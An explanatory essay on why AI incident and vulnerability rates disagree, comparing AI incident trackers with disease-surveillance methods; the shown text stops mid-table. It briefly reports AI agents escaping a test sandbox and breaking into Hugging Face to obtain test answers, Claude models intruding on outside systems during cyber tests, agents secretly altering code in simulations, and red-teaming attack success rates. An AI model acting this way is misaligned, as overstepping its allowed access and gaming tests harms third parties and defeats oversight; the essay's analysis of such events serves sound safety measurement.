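# Why AI incident and vulnerability rates disagree across studies, and how to harmonize them

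## What an incident or vulnerability rate is made of

An AI incident rate measures how often AI systems cause or contribute to harm. A vulnerability rate measures what share of AI systems, or of their components, contain a flaw that someone could exploit. Public databases, university groups, security scanners and AI companies all produce these rates, as well as rates of misbehaviour in tests. The figures differ widely, even when they seem to measure the same thing.

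The AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, while the OECD's automated news monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes both counts, along with hallucination rates for language models of 1.8% to 5.4% on one test and 22% to 94% on another. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that marketplaces for agent skills, the add-on packages that give an AI agent new functions, flag between 6% and 46.8% of their skills as malicious.

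Each of these rates depends on several choices, and a difference in any one of them can make two rates differ, even if neither is a mistake.

### The parts of a rate

A rate starts from a case definition, a written rule for which events count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions and found that they disagree on whether harm must have happened. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" as well as actual harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as actual harm and a "hazard" as potential harm, and the AI Index took its figure of 435 from the incidents only. The database's definition is therefore wider on this point, but its count is far smaller, so near misses can't explain the gap.

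A precise definition can still be a bad one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a safety test that counts a failure whenever a model's response contains the word "hibiscus". Every observer would get the same count, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

Studies that share a definition can still count different units. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) studied 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database. Those incidents had generated 565 media reports, so counting reports would give a number seven and a half times as high. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 77 matching entries for 2025,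 but removing duplicates and general articles left three individual cases. Counting entries can also understate the number of harms. The same paper found twelve matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated the harms behind them at between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the entries were general reports about large numbers of users or chatbots.

The denominator of the rate is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows it. In red teaming, where researchers attack a model to see what it will do, exposure is the number of attempts, and the researchers choose both how many to make and how hard to try. A 5% success rate in red teaming is therefore weak evidence of how many harms occur per million ordinary conversations.

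The sampling frame is the pool from which the items are drawn, such as one marketplace, English-language news or a particular list of models. The two hallucination tests in the AI Index cover mostly different models, but that probably explains little of the gap between their rates. An experimental version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 scores 5.3% on the lower-rate test, and DeepSeek V3.2 itself scores 82% on the other. The tests count different events as hallucinations. The lower-rate test has models summarise news articles and checks for invented details, while the other has them answer 6,000 knowledge questions and penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer.

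A detector then decides whether each item is a case. It may be a human reviewer, a scanner, a news search or another language model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) isolated the detector's effect. They collected responses from two older open models under attack and ran eight automated judges from the research literature on the identical text. They then compared the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having worked. For one of the models, Llama 3, the rate on the same 520 responses was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another.

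The remaining component is ascertainment, the share of real cases that someone detects and records. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, a case of disease is recorded only if the patient comes to medical attention, a clinician makes the diagnosis, and somebody reports it. Similarly, a harm from an AI system reaches a news-based database only if the victim notices it and connects it to the system, and a journalist finds it worth a story. Abraham and colleagues could check this for driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four driverless-car incidents in any month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month. Part of that difference comes from definitions, since the state requires reports of every collision, not only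 the newsworthy ones.

Automated monitoring inside companies has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Four kinds of event

Much confusion comes from comparing counts of different kinds of events. In this section, an incident is an event that has caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driverless car stopping just short of a pedestrian. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

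A vulnerability is a flaw that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 agent skills whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned addresses on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone could have registered the old account names and put hostile code where the skills used to be, so the researchers reserved the names themselves. The count of 121 vulnerable skills doesn't measure the number of victims, which may well be zero.

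An evaluation failure is bad behaviour by a model in a test. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. They call these failures "early warning signs" and say they are "not real-world incidents". Such results show what a model can do under the test conditions. To estimate the number of incidents from them, a developer would also need to know how often those conditions arise in use, which is usually unknown.

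One event can belong to two of these categories. Anthropic (2026) examined cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. These cases were both evaluation failures and incidents. Their number also depends on the unit counted, since Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven test runs.

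### New cases and existing cases

The word "rate" is often used for two measures that epidemiologists keep separate, incidence and prevalence. Incidence counts new cases over a period, according to a University of Washington epidemiology course, so collisions per million miles is an incidence rate. Prevalence is the proportion of a defined population that has a condition at a given time, according to the public health teaching site HealthKnowledge. An example is the share of skills in a marketplace that contain a flaw today.

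Prevalence can change while incidence stays the same, because prevalence also depends on how long each case lasts. If developers introduce ten new flaws every month and repair each one after a month, about ten are open at any time. If each repair takes a year, about 120 are open, although incidence is still ten a month.

The share of organisations that report any AI incident does not show how many incidents each one had. In a survey in the AI Index, 8% of organisations reported an incident in 2024, and 8% did in 2025. Among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

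### Why records can rise while risk falls

If every record is a real case and appears only once, the parts fit together in a simple identity:

**recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × ascertainment**

Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al. both say that a raw count mixes these factors together. The two papers share three authors, so they are hardly independent sources, but the point is a matter of arithmetic and needs little corroboration.

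In a hypothetical example, people use an AI product 100 million times in year one. It causes 10 harms per million uses, and public databases record 5% of the harms. That gives 1,000 harms and 50 records. In year two, people use the product 300 million times, and a safety fix lowers the rate to 5 harms per million uses. Journalists have also learned what to look for, and the recorded share rises to 10%. That gives 1,500 harms and 150 records.

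Across the same two years, the number of records tripled, the number of harms grew by half, and the harm per use halved. A government planning services for victims needs the number of harms, while a buyer deciding whether the product has become safer needs the harm per use. Neither can work out the figure they need from the record counts of 50 and 150 alone.

Steady ascertainment would help with part of this. If the databases had kept recording 5% of harms, they would have shown 75 cases in year two, up by half, matching the rise in real harms. The CDC similarly notes that a disease surveillance system that misses many cases can still track a trend as long as the share it catches stays reasonably constant. But we would still need a figure for exposure to show that each use had become less dangerous.

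Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm study shows much the same pattern as the invented example. They estimated that US conversations in which people sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60% to a third, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published percentages for its own products to every other chatbot. The group calculated only a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

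### When the detector is wrong

Real records also contain false alarms, and three measures describe how much to trust a detector. The table shows these measures for two of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested, calculated from 1,040 responses from the two models. One of the researchers had read all the responses and labelled 48 as successful attacks.

| Measure | Meaning | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation |
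| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the detector flags | 45 of 48 (94%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 972 of 992 (98%) | 947 of 992 (95%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged items that are true cases | 45 of 65 (69%) | 13 of 58 (22%) |

One person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than as the truth. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 responses, a success rate of 5.6%, which is only a point above the 4.6% in the human labels. But if those labels are correct, it missed most of the real successes and raised 45 false alarms. The two kinds of error roughly cancelled out, so a plausible total is weak evidence that a detector works.

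Llama Guard 3 correctly classifies about 98% of the non-cases, but nearly a third of its flags are still wrong because non-cases outnumber cases by about twenty to one. If only five of the 1,040 responses had been real successes, about four in five flags would have been false at the same sensitivity and specificity. The rarer the cases are, the more a count of flags reflects the detector's errors.

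Before applying the identity to such data, one therefore has to multiply the number of records by the positive predictive value. Few published counts come with that value.

### What to fix first

Researchers differ, more in emphasis than in open argument, over which part of a rate most needs repair. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD, starts with the case definition because clear shared terms are essential for managing risks and making different countries' systems work together. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues would start with data on exposure and reporting, because without it a more dangerous system looks the same as a more popular one. Holzbauer and colleagues focus on detection tools, and would treat their flags as alerts to investigate in context rather than as conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues focus on the quantity an evaluation is meant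 to measure, and argue that attack success rates can be compared only when they are valid measurements of things that it makes sense to compare.

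## How disease surveillance makes case counts comparable

Public health agencies have worked for decades to make counts from different observers comparable. State laws in the US require health-care providers and laboratories to report certain diseases, and state health departments pass the reports on to the CDC. Until 1990, the departments had no common rules for what counted as a case. They often applied different criteria to similar cases, which made the totals less useful, according to the CDC's 1997 handbook *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance*. In October 1990, the CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the professional body for state disease trackers, published the first uniform definitions.

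Uniform definitions alone do not make case counts comparable, because definitions change, reports arrive late, and some cases are never recorded. Epidemiologists have a method for handling each of these problems, and most of the methods need only simple arithmetic.

### What a case definition contains

A case definition can draw on clinical, laboratory and epidemiological criteria. Clinical criteria are symptoms and signs, such as fever or rash. Laboratory criteria specify which tests count and what result they must give. Epidemiological criteria concern a patient's links to other cases, such as having had contact with a sick person or eaten a meal that made other people ill.

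The evidence needed to confirm a case depends on the disease. In the 1997 handbook, a positive laboratory test is enough for chlamydia, which often causes no symptoms in women. Someone with symptoms of foodborne botulism can be a confirmed case without a positive test if they ate the same food as someone who tested positive. Toxic shock syndrome has no confirmatory test, so its definition is based on clinical findings.

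Each case then falls into a tier based on the strength of its evidence. A suspected case usually has symptoms that fit the disease but little other evidence. A probable case has stronger evidence, and a confirmed case meets the full criteria. The exact definitions vary by disease, and some diseases don't use all three tiers. For example, the handbook defines both probable and confirmed cases of brucellosis, but states were to report only confirmed cases of cholera.

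A total labelled "cases" may include or exclude probable cases. PAHO (2026), the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, lists 5,461 measles cases in Canada for 2025 and notes in a footnote that this count includes probable cases. A reader who missed the footnote could easily compare that number with another country's count of confirmed cases.

For case counts to be comparable, every state has to apply the same surveillance definition, even if it gets some patients wrong. A doctor diagnosing one patient can use any evidence available, and may reasonably diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't meet the definition. CDC warns against using its definitions as the sole basis for diagnosis, or to decide what insurers should pay for. It also warns health officials not to wait for a case to meet the definition before they act to contain an outbreak. An AI company could likewise switch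 off a faulty system before anyone had decided whether the event counted as an incident.

### The measles definition, line by line

The current US definition of measles, CSTE's *Measles (Rubeola) 2013 Case Definition* (2013), opens with a clinical description: a generalised rash lasting at least three days, a temperature of at least 101°F (38.3°C), and either a cough, a runny nose or red eyes.

A probable case must match all of that description, with no other diagnosis more likely. The patient must also have had no laboratory test, or only an uninformative one. Finally, the patient must have no known link to a confirmed case, because a link would move the patient up to the next tier.

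A confirmed case needs a rash, a fever and one of five other pieces of evidence. Four are laboratory results: live virus from a specimen, the virus's genetic material, a significant rise in IgG antibodies, or a positive test for IgM antibodies, which the body makes early in an infection. The fifth is a direct link to a case that one of those tests confirmed, so a case can be confirmed without testing the patient. The fever does not have to reach 38.3°C and the rash does not have to last three days, so a confirmed case can be milder than a probable one.

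Two footnotes exclude false positives. A laboratory result doesn't count if a measles vaccination 6 to 45 days earlier explains it, since the vaccine contains a weakened live virus. A positive IgM test doesn't count if more specific testing has ruled measles out.

Four invented patients show how the lines work together.

| Patient | Classification | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-day rash, 39°C and a cough, with no test and no known contact | Probable | Full clinical description, no other evidence |
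| The same symptoms, and a brother at home has tested positive | Confirmed | Direct link to a laboratory-confirmed case |
| One-day rash and 38°C, with the virus's genetic material in a throat swab | Confirmed | Laboratory evidence relaxes the symptom thresholds |
| Rash and fever ten days after vaccination, with the same swab result | Not a case, if the vaccine explains the result | Vaccination footnote |

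The definition also classifies cases by where the infection came from. A case counts as imported if the patient was exposed abroad during the 7 to 21 days before the rash, developed the rash within 21 days of entering the US, and had no known exposure in the US. All other cases count as US-acquired. The distinction matters because the US has had official measles elimination status since 2000, and the definition treats a chain of transmission that continues for 12 months as endemic.

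The earlier measles definition from CDC (1996) had a suspected tier for "any febrile illness accompanied by rash", which would include many other childhood infections. CSTE dropped that tier in 2013 because the CDC did not accept reports of suspected cases.

In January 2026, CSTE added guidance on the fifth kind of evidence, the direct link. During a large outbreak in the southwestern US in 2025, fewer people took part in testing, so officials had fewer laboratory-confirmed cases to link others to, and their counts understated the outbreak. The guidance allows a broader reading of "link" while measles is spreading in a community. But it is optional, so two states with identical outbreaks can now report different numbers of confirmed cases. Also in January, Oregon Health Authority (2026) revised its measles guidelines to match the CSTE definition, so that its counts would not differ from the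 CDC's. Oregon's "confirmed" cases now include those it used to call "presumptive".

### Who changes a definition

The CDC updates its list of definitions every year from CSTE's "position statements", which are formal proposals that CSTE's members write and vote on. Under CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* (2020), a member normally submits a proposal at least 13 weeks before the annual meeting in June. It must contain the whole definition, the reasons for it, its revision history and a technical supplement that turns the wording into logic a computer can apply. Specialists review it first, then board members, then the full membership. At the meeting a committee debates it, and each state and territory casts one vote, so the definition is decided by the health departments that will have to use it.

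Urgent proposals can move faster. When the COVID-19 pandemic forced CSTE to cancel its 2020 conference, members submitted three urgent proposals by 7 August, and the executive board approved two of them nine weeks later, on 9 October. Those two would lapse unless the members ratified them at the next annual meeting.

### What a new definition does to a count

Before 1993, an American adult or adolescent with HIV counted as an AIDS case after developing one of 23 listed conditions. On 1 January 1993, the CDC added three more illnesses and a laboratory criterion. Anyone with HIV now counted if they had fewer than 200 CD4+ cells per microlitre of blood or if those cells made up less than 14% of their lymphocytes. CD4+ cells are the immune cells that HIV destroys, and patients typically meet this criterion before the listed illnesses appear.

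Reported AIDS cases rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*. But health departments reported 55,432 of the 1993 cases based on criteria that the expanded definition added. The other 48,068 qualified under the old criteria, 2% fewer than in 1992.

Much of the jump came from a backlog of people who had already met the new criteria. Doctors had diagnosed 56% of the 1993 cases in earlier years, compared with 42% of the cases reported in 1992. Reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the fourth as health departments worked through the backlog. A new series starting in 1993 would have shown AIDS falling quickly, which would have been as misleading as the doubling.

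Case counts jumped more sharply in the Chinese province of Hubei in February 2020, when it began to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed with COVID-19 from clinical evidence, without laboratory confirmation. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February records 14,840 new cases from Hubei overnight, of which 13,332 were clinically diagnosed. Under the old rule, Hubei would have reported 1,508, about a tenth as many.

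WHO left the clinically diagnosed cases out of its totals that day "for consistency". It asked China when they had occurred and whether officials had simply moved them from the list of suspected cases. The next day, WHO printed the two kinds in separate columns, with 36,602 laboratory-confirmed and 15,384 clinically diagnosed cases in Hubei to date. Readers could use the first column to continue the old series, or add the two to see how many people were ill. Only the first column allowed a fair comparison between provinces, because no other province had reported any clinically diagnosed cases.

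China issued seven versions of its case definition in the first wave, mostly broadening it as knowledge grew, according to *How would changes in case definitions affect inferences on the transmission dynamics*, a research summary from the University of Hong Kong's public health school. The researchers estimated that China would have confirmed more than 230,000 cases if it had used the fifth version throughout and had enough tests. The estimate reflects both changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the definition.

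### Joining the old series to the new

Reporting the old and new counts in two columns works well while an agency can keep counting both ways. Usually the agency wants to stop using the old definition, and then it needs a bridging study, which classifies the same sample of cases under both definitions.

Cause-of-death statistics have the best-known examples. In 1999 the US moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which changed the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several. The National Center for Health Statistics took deaths from 1996 that it had already coded under the old rules and coded them again under the new ones. For each cause it then published a comparability ratio:

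**comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new rules ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old rules**

The preliminary ratio was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and about 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease. Both sets of counts covered the same deaths, so neither ratio reflects a change in health. Under the new rules, coders more often treated pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the certificate and assigned the death to that illness.

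An analyst converts an old count to the new rules by multiplying it by the ratio. Suppose a region recorded 1,000 influenza and pneumonia deaths in the last year of the old rules and 720 in the first year of the new ones. The 1,000 deaths are equivalent to about 700 under the new rules, so deaths from these causes rose by about 3%, even though the raw count fell by 28%. A ratio is reliable only for a mix of cases similar to the sample's, so one from a whole country may be wrong for a single age group.

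The CDC couldn't reclassify its AIDS cases in this way. Many people who qualified through their CD4+ count had not yet developed any of the older listed illnesses, and some who had developed one were recorded only under the new criterion. The 2% fall in old-definition cases was therefore unreliable too. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* used data from a separate study of people with HIV to estimate when each of these patients would have developed a listed illness. The median wait was 19 months. The agency added the estimated illnesses to the observed ones, adjusted both for late reports, and estimated that about 60,000 people developed a listed illness in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993.

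So the adjusted increase was about 3%, compared with 111% in the raw reports. Even the 3% is uncertain, because the CDC had too little data to make the same adjustment for patients who qualified through the three newly added illnesses. These patients made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 one. Removing them would leave about 57,600 cases in 1992 and 57,000 in 1993, a slight fall. That probably overcorrects, since some of them would have gone on to develop one of the illnesses already on the list. The adjusted estimates are good enough to rule out a doubling, but not to determine whether AIDS was growing slowly or not at all.

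If an agency changes its case definition and has no way to convert between old and new counts, it may have to give up on comparing them. Until 2022, US states needed clinical information to count a case of Lyme disease. Collecting it had become too much work for some of the worst-affected states, which adopted their own rules. A new definition then let high-incidence states count cases from positive laboratory results alone. Reported cases nationwide reached 62,551 in 2022, up 68.5% on the 2017–2019 average, and in Massachusetts they rose from 144 to 5,052. In *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, Kugeler, Earley and colleagues attribute the national increase mainly to the new method and conclude that the change rules out detailed comparison with earlier years.

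The new rule made case counts easier to compare among high-incidence states, but harder to compare with those states' earlier counts. It also made the meaning of the tiers depend on a state's incidence. Under the CDC (2022) definition, high-incidence states have no confirmed tier, so a positive confirmatory test makes a case only "probable". In a low-incidence state, the same result makes a case "confirmed" if the patient has matching symptoms.

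### Reports that arrive late

The latest months in a surveillance series nearly always look too low because some of their cases have not yet been reported. Epidemiologists correct for this using older months, whose reports are now complete. They calculate what share of those cases had been reported after one month, two months and so on, then divide each recent count by the matching share. If 60% of cases are usually reported within a month, and 30 have been reported for last month so far, the estimate for last month is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50.

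The correction assumes that reporting delays stay the same. For people reported under the new AIDS criteria, the median time from diagnosis to report fell from nine months to four during 1993. If reporting speeds up and the analyst doesn't notice, the estimate will be too high. If 90% of those 50 cases had been reported within the month, the count would have been 45, and dividing by the old 60% would have given an estimate of 75.

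Abraham and colleagues corrected the AI Incident Database for reporting delays. The mean delay was 170 days for driverless-car incidents, while the median for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. These figures suggest that each type of incident needs its own correction, but they don't show how much faster deepfake reports arrive, because a few very late reports can pull a mean far above a median.

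But late reporting explains little of the gap between the database and California's mandatory collision reports. Abraham and colleagues shifted the two monthly series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month lag, was only 0.2 and was not statistically significant. Correcting for delays also can't account for the many cases that are never reported.

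### Cases on nobody's list

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases appear on none of the lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 200 people with a disease, a laboratory has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The laboratory found 30 of the hospital's 200 patients, or 15%. If it found the same share of all patients, its 150 are 15% of the total, which must be 1,000. In general:

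**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of cases on both, and N is the estimated total. The two lists together contain 320 different people, so an estimated 680 are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on m. If the two lists spell names differently and the analyst finds only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimate rises to 1,500. The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other.

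This method does not suit the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because they are not independent. Both rely on news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so an incident that journalists ignore will probably be missing from both.

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms in a year and journalists report 300 of them. One tracker records 200 of the 300 and another records 150, each at random. The second tracker has half of the reported harms, so it should have about half of the first tracker's 200, an overlap of about 100. The formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, which is correct for reported harms but less than a third of the real total. In practice the estimate would probably be even lower, because both trackers are more likely to record the biggest stories, which increases the overlap.

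Lists that draw on sources with little overlap can also distort the estimate. If one tracker read only English-language news and the other only Chinese-language news, they would share few incidents and the estimate would be far too high. A useful second list of AI incidents would have to use the same case definition but find cases through a source other than news, such as insurance claims or complaints to regulators.

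### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The same arithmetic works for any kind of case. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems to pathogens because both reach populations of unknown size and produce harms that people report only patchily. Abraham and colleagues go further and sort types of AI incident into phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. With existing methods, an AI incident tracker could record when an event happened as well as when the report appeared, and reclassify a sample of its old entries whenever its definition changed.

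The analogy is weaker on evidence. A measles test gives evidence that doesn't depend on the patient's account or the doctor's opinion, whereas no comparable test shows that an AI system caused a harm. A workable definition is still possible without such a test, as toxic shock syndrome shows. But a laboratory test also lets epidemiologists check how often the clinical criteria are wrong. People classifying AI incidents can often only compare one reviewer's judgment with another's, so a definition could produce consistent classifications without anyone knowing whether they were accurate. Logs and transcripts help a great deal where they exist, because they record what the system did, but they don't always record what happened to the person afterwards.

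Causation is even harder, because an AI incident by definition requires some connection between the system and the harm, whereas a person with measles counts as a case no matter who infected them. When someone dies by suicide after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot, the death is certain, but the parties to the lawsuits dispute whether the chatbot contributed to it. The closest medical equivalent is choosing one underlying cause on a death certificate, where a change of rules alone removed 30% of influenza and pneumonia deaths from the count. Mengesha and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their self-harm study by counting conversations with harmful responses, which a reviewer can judge from a transcript. Their count therefore includes conversations after which nobody came to harm.

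AI systems also change much faster than most diseases. US officials still use a measles definition from 2013, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot every few months and keep the product's name. A comparability ratio or delay correction calculated from last year's incidents may not fit this year's, and CSTE's nine-week emergency procedure would be slow for a product that changes monthly. Definitions would probably last longer if they described the event rather than the technology.

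Finally, some people who misuse AI deliberately keep their actions out of the statistics, which a virus cannot do. Abraham and colleagues note that deepfake creators are often anonymous and that no regulator counts deepfake incidents against the scale of their use. A fraudster who clones a voice benefits if the victim never realises the call was fake. As attackers get better at this, recorded cases can fall while harm rises, and capture-recapture will not find victims who have no chance of appearing on any list. The 2025 measles outbreak posed a milder version of this problem because people avoided tests, but officials could still trace many of them through their contacts. Investigators can sometimes link frauds through a shared phone number or bank account, but only until the attacker changes them.

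## The case for one shared definition of an AI incident

In 1990, US health agencies began to make their case counts comparable by agreeing on what a case was. Some organisations want to do the same for AI incidents. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, reporting has to be consistent and interoperable across the world so that policymakers and the operators of AI systems can learn from failures elsewhere. In 2025, Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, built on the OECD's definition to propose standard components for mandatory incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues, who review that proposal, think that conflicting legal definitions "must ultimately be reconciled", but they also list whether to standardise definitions as an open problem.

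The best reason to begin with the definition is that the other repairs depend on it. Calculating harms per million conversations requires deciding which conversations count as harmful, and measuring a detector's sensitivity requires a rule for what counts as a true case. Legal definitions determine which events a company must report, and a company that offers the same model in Europe and California has to apply two different ones. Agreeing on a definition also takes fairly few resources, since it doesn't require access to any company's logs.

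These arguments show that every count needs a definition. To show that all counts need the same one, supporters of a shared definition must also show that current definitions classify real events differently. The definitions do differ in this way, but the trackers also differ in ways that no definition would fix.

### Where the trackers get their incidents

The three main public trackers of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository.

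Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to admit it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five conditions that must be met: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Editors normally reject chatbot outages, even when many users complain, and laboratory demonstrations of security flaws. An invented legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if it is only in a private draft.

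By the end of July 2026, the database's numbering had reached incident 1,618, according to Atherton (2026). Editors had added 148 incidents since the start of May, including some from earlier years and a cluster of reports from Kosovo. A chart of incidents by date added would partly show what the editors had been working on.

The OECD's monitor uses language models rather than editors to classify events. Its news comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles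 as hazards. The wording of news stories can therefore affect whether the monitor records a harm as having happened.

The OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026, nearly twelve times the AI Incident Database's July total. It had listed about 17,629 in mid-September, so it was adding roughly 23 a day. Its methodology page gives two averages, about 10 and about 30 a day, and the recent rate is closer to the higher one.

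AIAAIC also accepts reports from the public. Its definition includes potential harm, but the event must be sudden and publicly known.

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor for incidents that affected workers. The monitor's "workers" tag returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 to the start of August 2024. The database had no equivalent tag, so Ledford ran keyword searches on all 721 incidents it then held, read the results and kept only 57, even though these searches weren't limited by country or year.

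Definitions explain part of this gap. About 35% of the monitor's worker incidents were threats of future harm, which Ledford excluded from the other set. Removing them leaves about 390, still nearly seven times the 57 in the other set. The "workers" tag also covered people who build AI systems, while Ledford left out disputes about hiring and firing inside AI companies. Search terms also mattered. All six incidents Ledford found by searching for "scheduling" concerned labour, compared with 11 of the 33 found with "compensation".

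Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. A shared definition of an incident would have settled whether to count future threats, but not which incidents concern labour. The database's editors would also still have been unable to cover as much news as the OECD's software.

### Six definitions side by side

The table paraphrases six definitions. The first four come from trackers and researchers, and the last two are law.

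| Definition | What counts | Must harm have happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | No |
| AIAAIC: "AI incident" | A sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that the public has learned of and that does or could do harm | No |
| OECD: "AI incident" | One or more events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Yes; potential harm is a "hazard" |
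| CSET: "AI harm" | An entity experiences a harm event or a "harm issue" with a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system | No |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | An AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes |
| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, or from loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception |

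The definitions differ on how severe the harm must be, as well as on near misses. For Atherton and McGregor, a court filing that somebody had to correct is enough, as is brief damage to a person's reputation. In California, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

Definitions of an AI incident also differ on causation. The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The OECD and the EU accept an indirect link, but CSET requires a direct one. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that applying CSET's four elements (an entity, a harm, a direct link and an AI system) can change how sectors compare. Among the incidents classified, 15 took place in education and 16 in law enforcement, but only six of the education incidents met all four elements,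 compared with 14 of those in law enforcement.

The measles definition sorts cases into tiers by the strength of the evidence, but none of the six AI incident definitions does. The AI Incident Database records allegations, and its editors add words such as "reportedly" to the titles. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but the organisation does not independently check the news articles it uses, so "actual" harm in its data means harm that journalists reported as having happened.

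The legal definitions also determine how quickly companies must report an incident. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers file these reports confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). A tracker based on news coverage would not automatically include them.

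### Three events under all six definitions

Three events show where the definitions differ. In the first, a hypothetical case, a driverless car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian and the car kills her.

The second event is real and happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that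 Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

The third event is hypothetical. A doctor asks a hospital chatbot for a child's dose of a drug. The chatbot answers with ten times the correct dose, and the doctor orders it. A nurse notices the error before giving the drug, and a local newspaper later reports it.

The table applies the published wording of each definition. Only California's answer on the Hugging Face breach comes from an official.

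| Definition | Fatal crash | Hugging Face breach | Wrong dose caught by a nurse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident | Incident (near harm) |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Probably an incident | Probably not, without a disruption or crisis |
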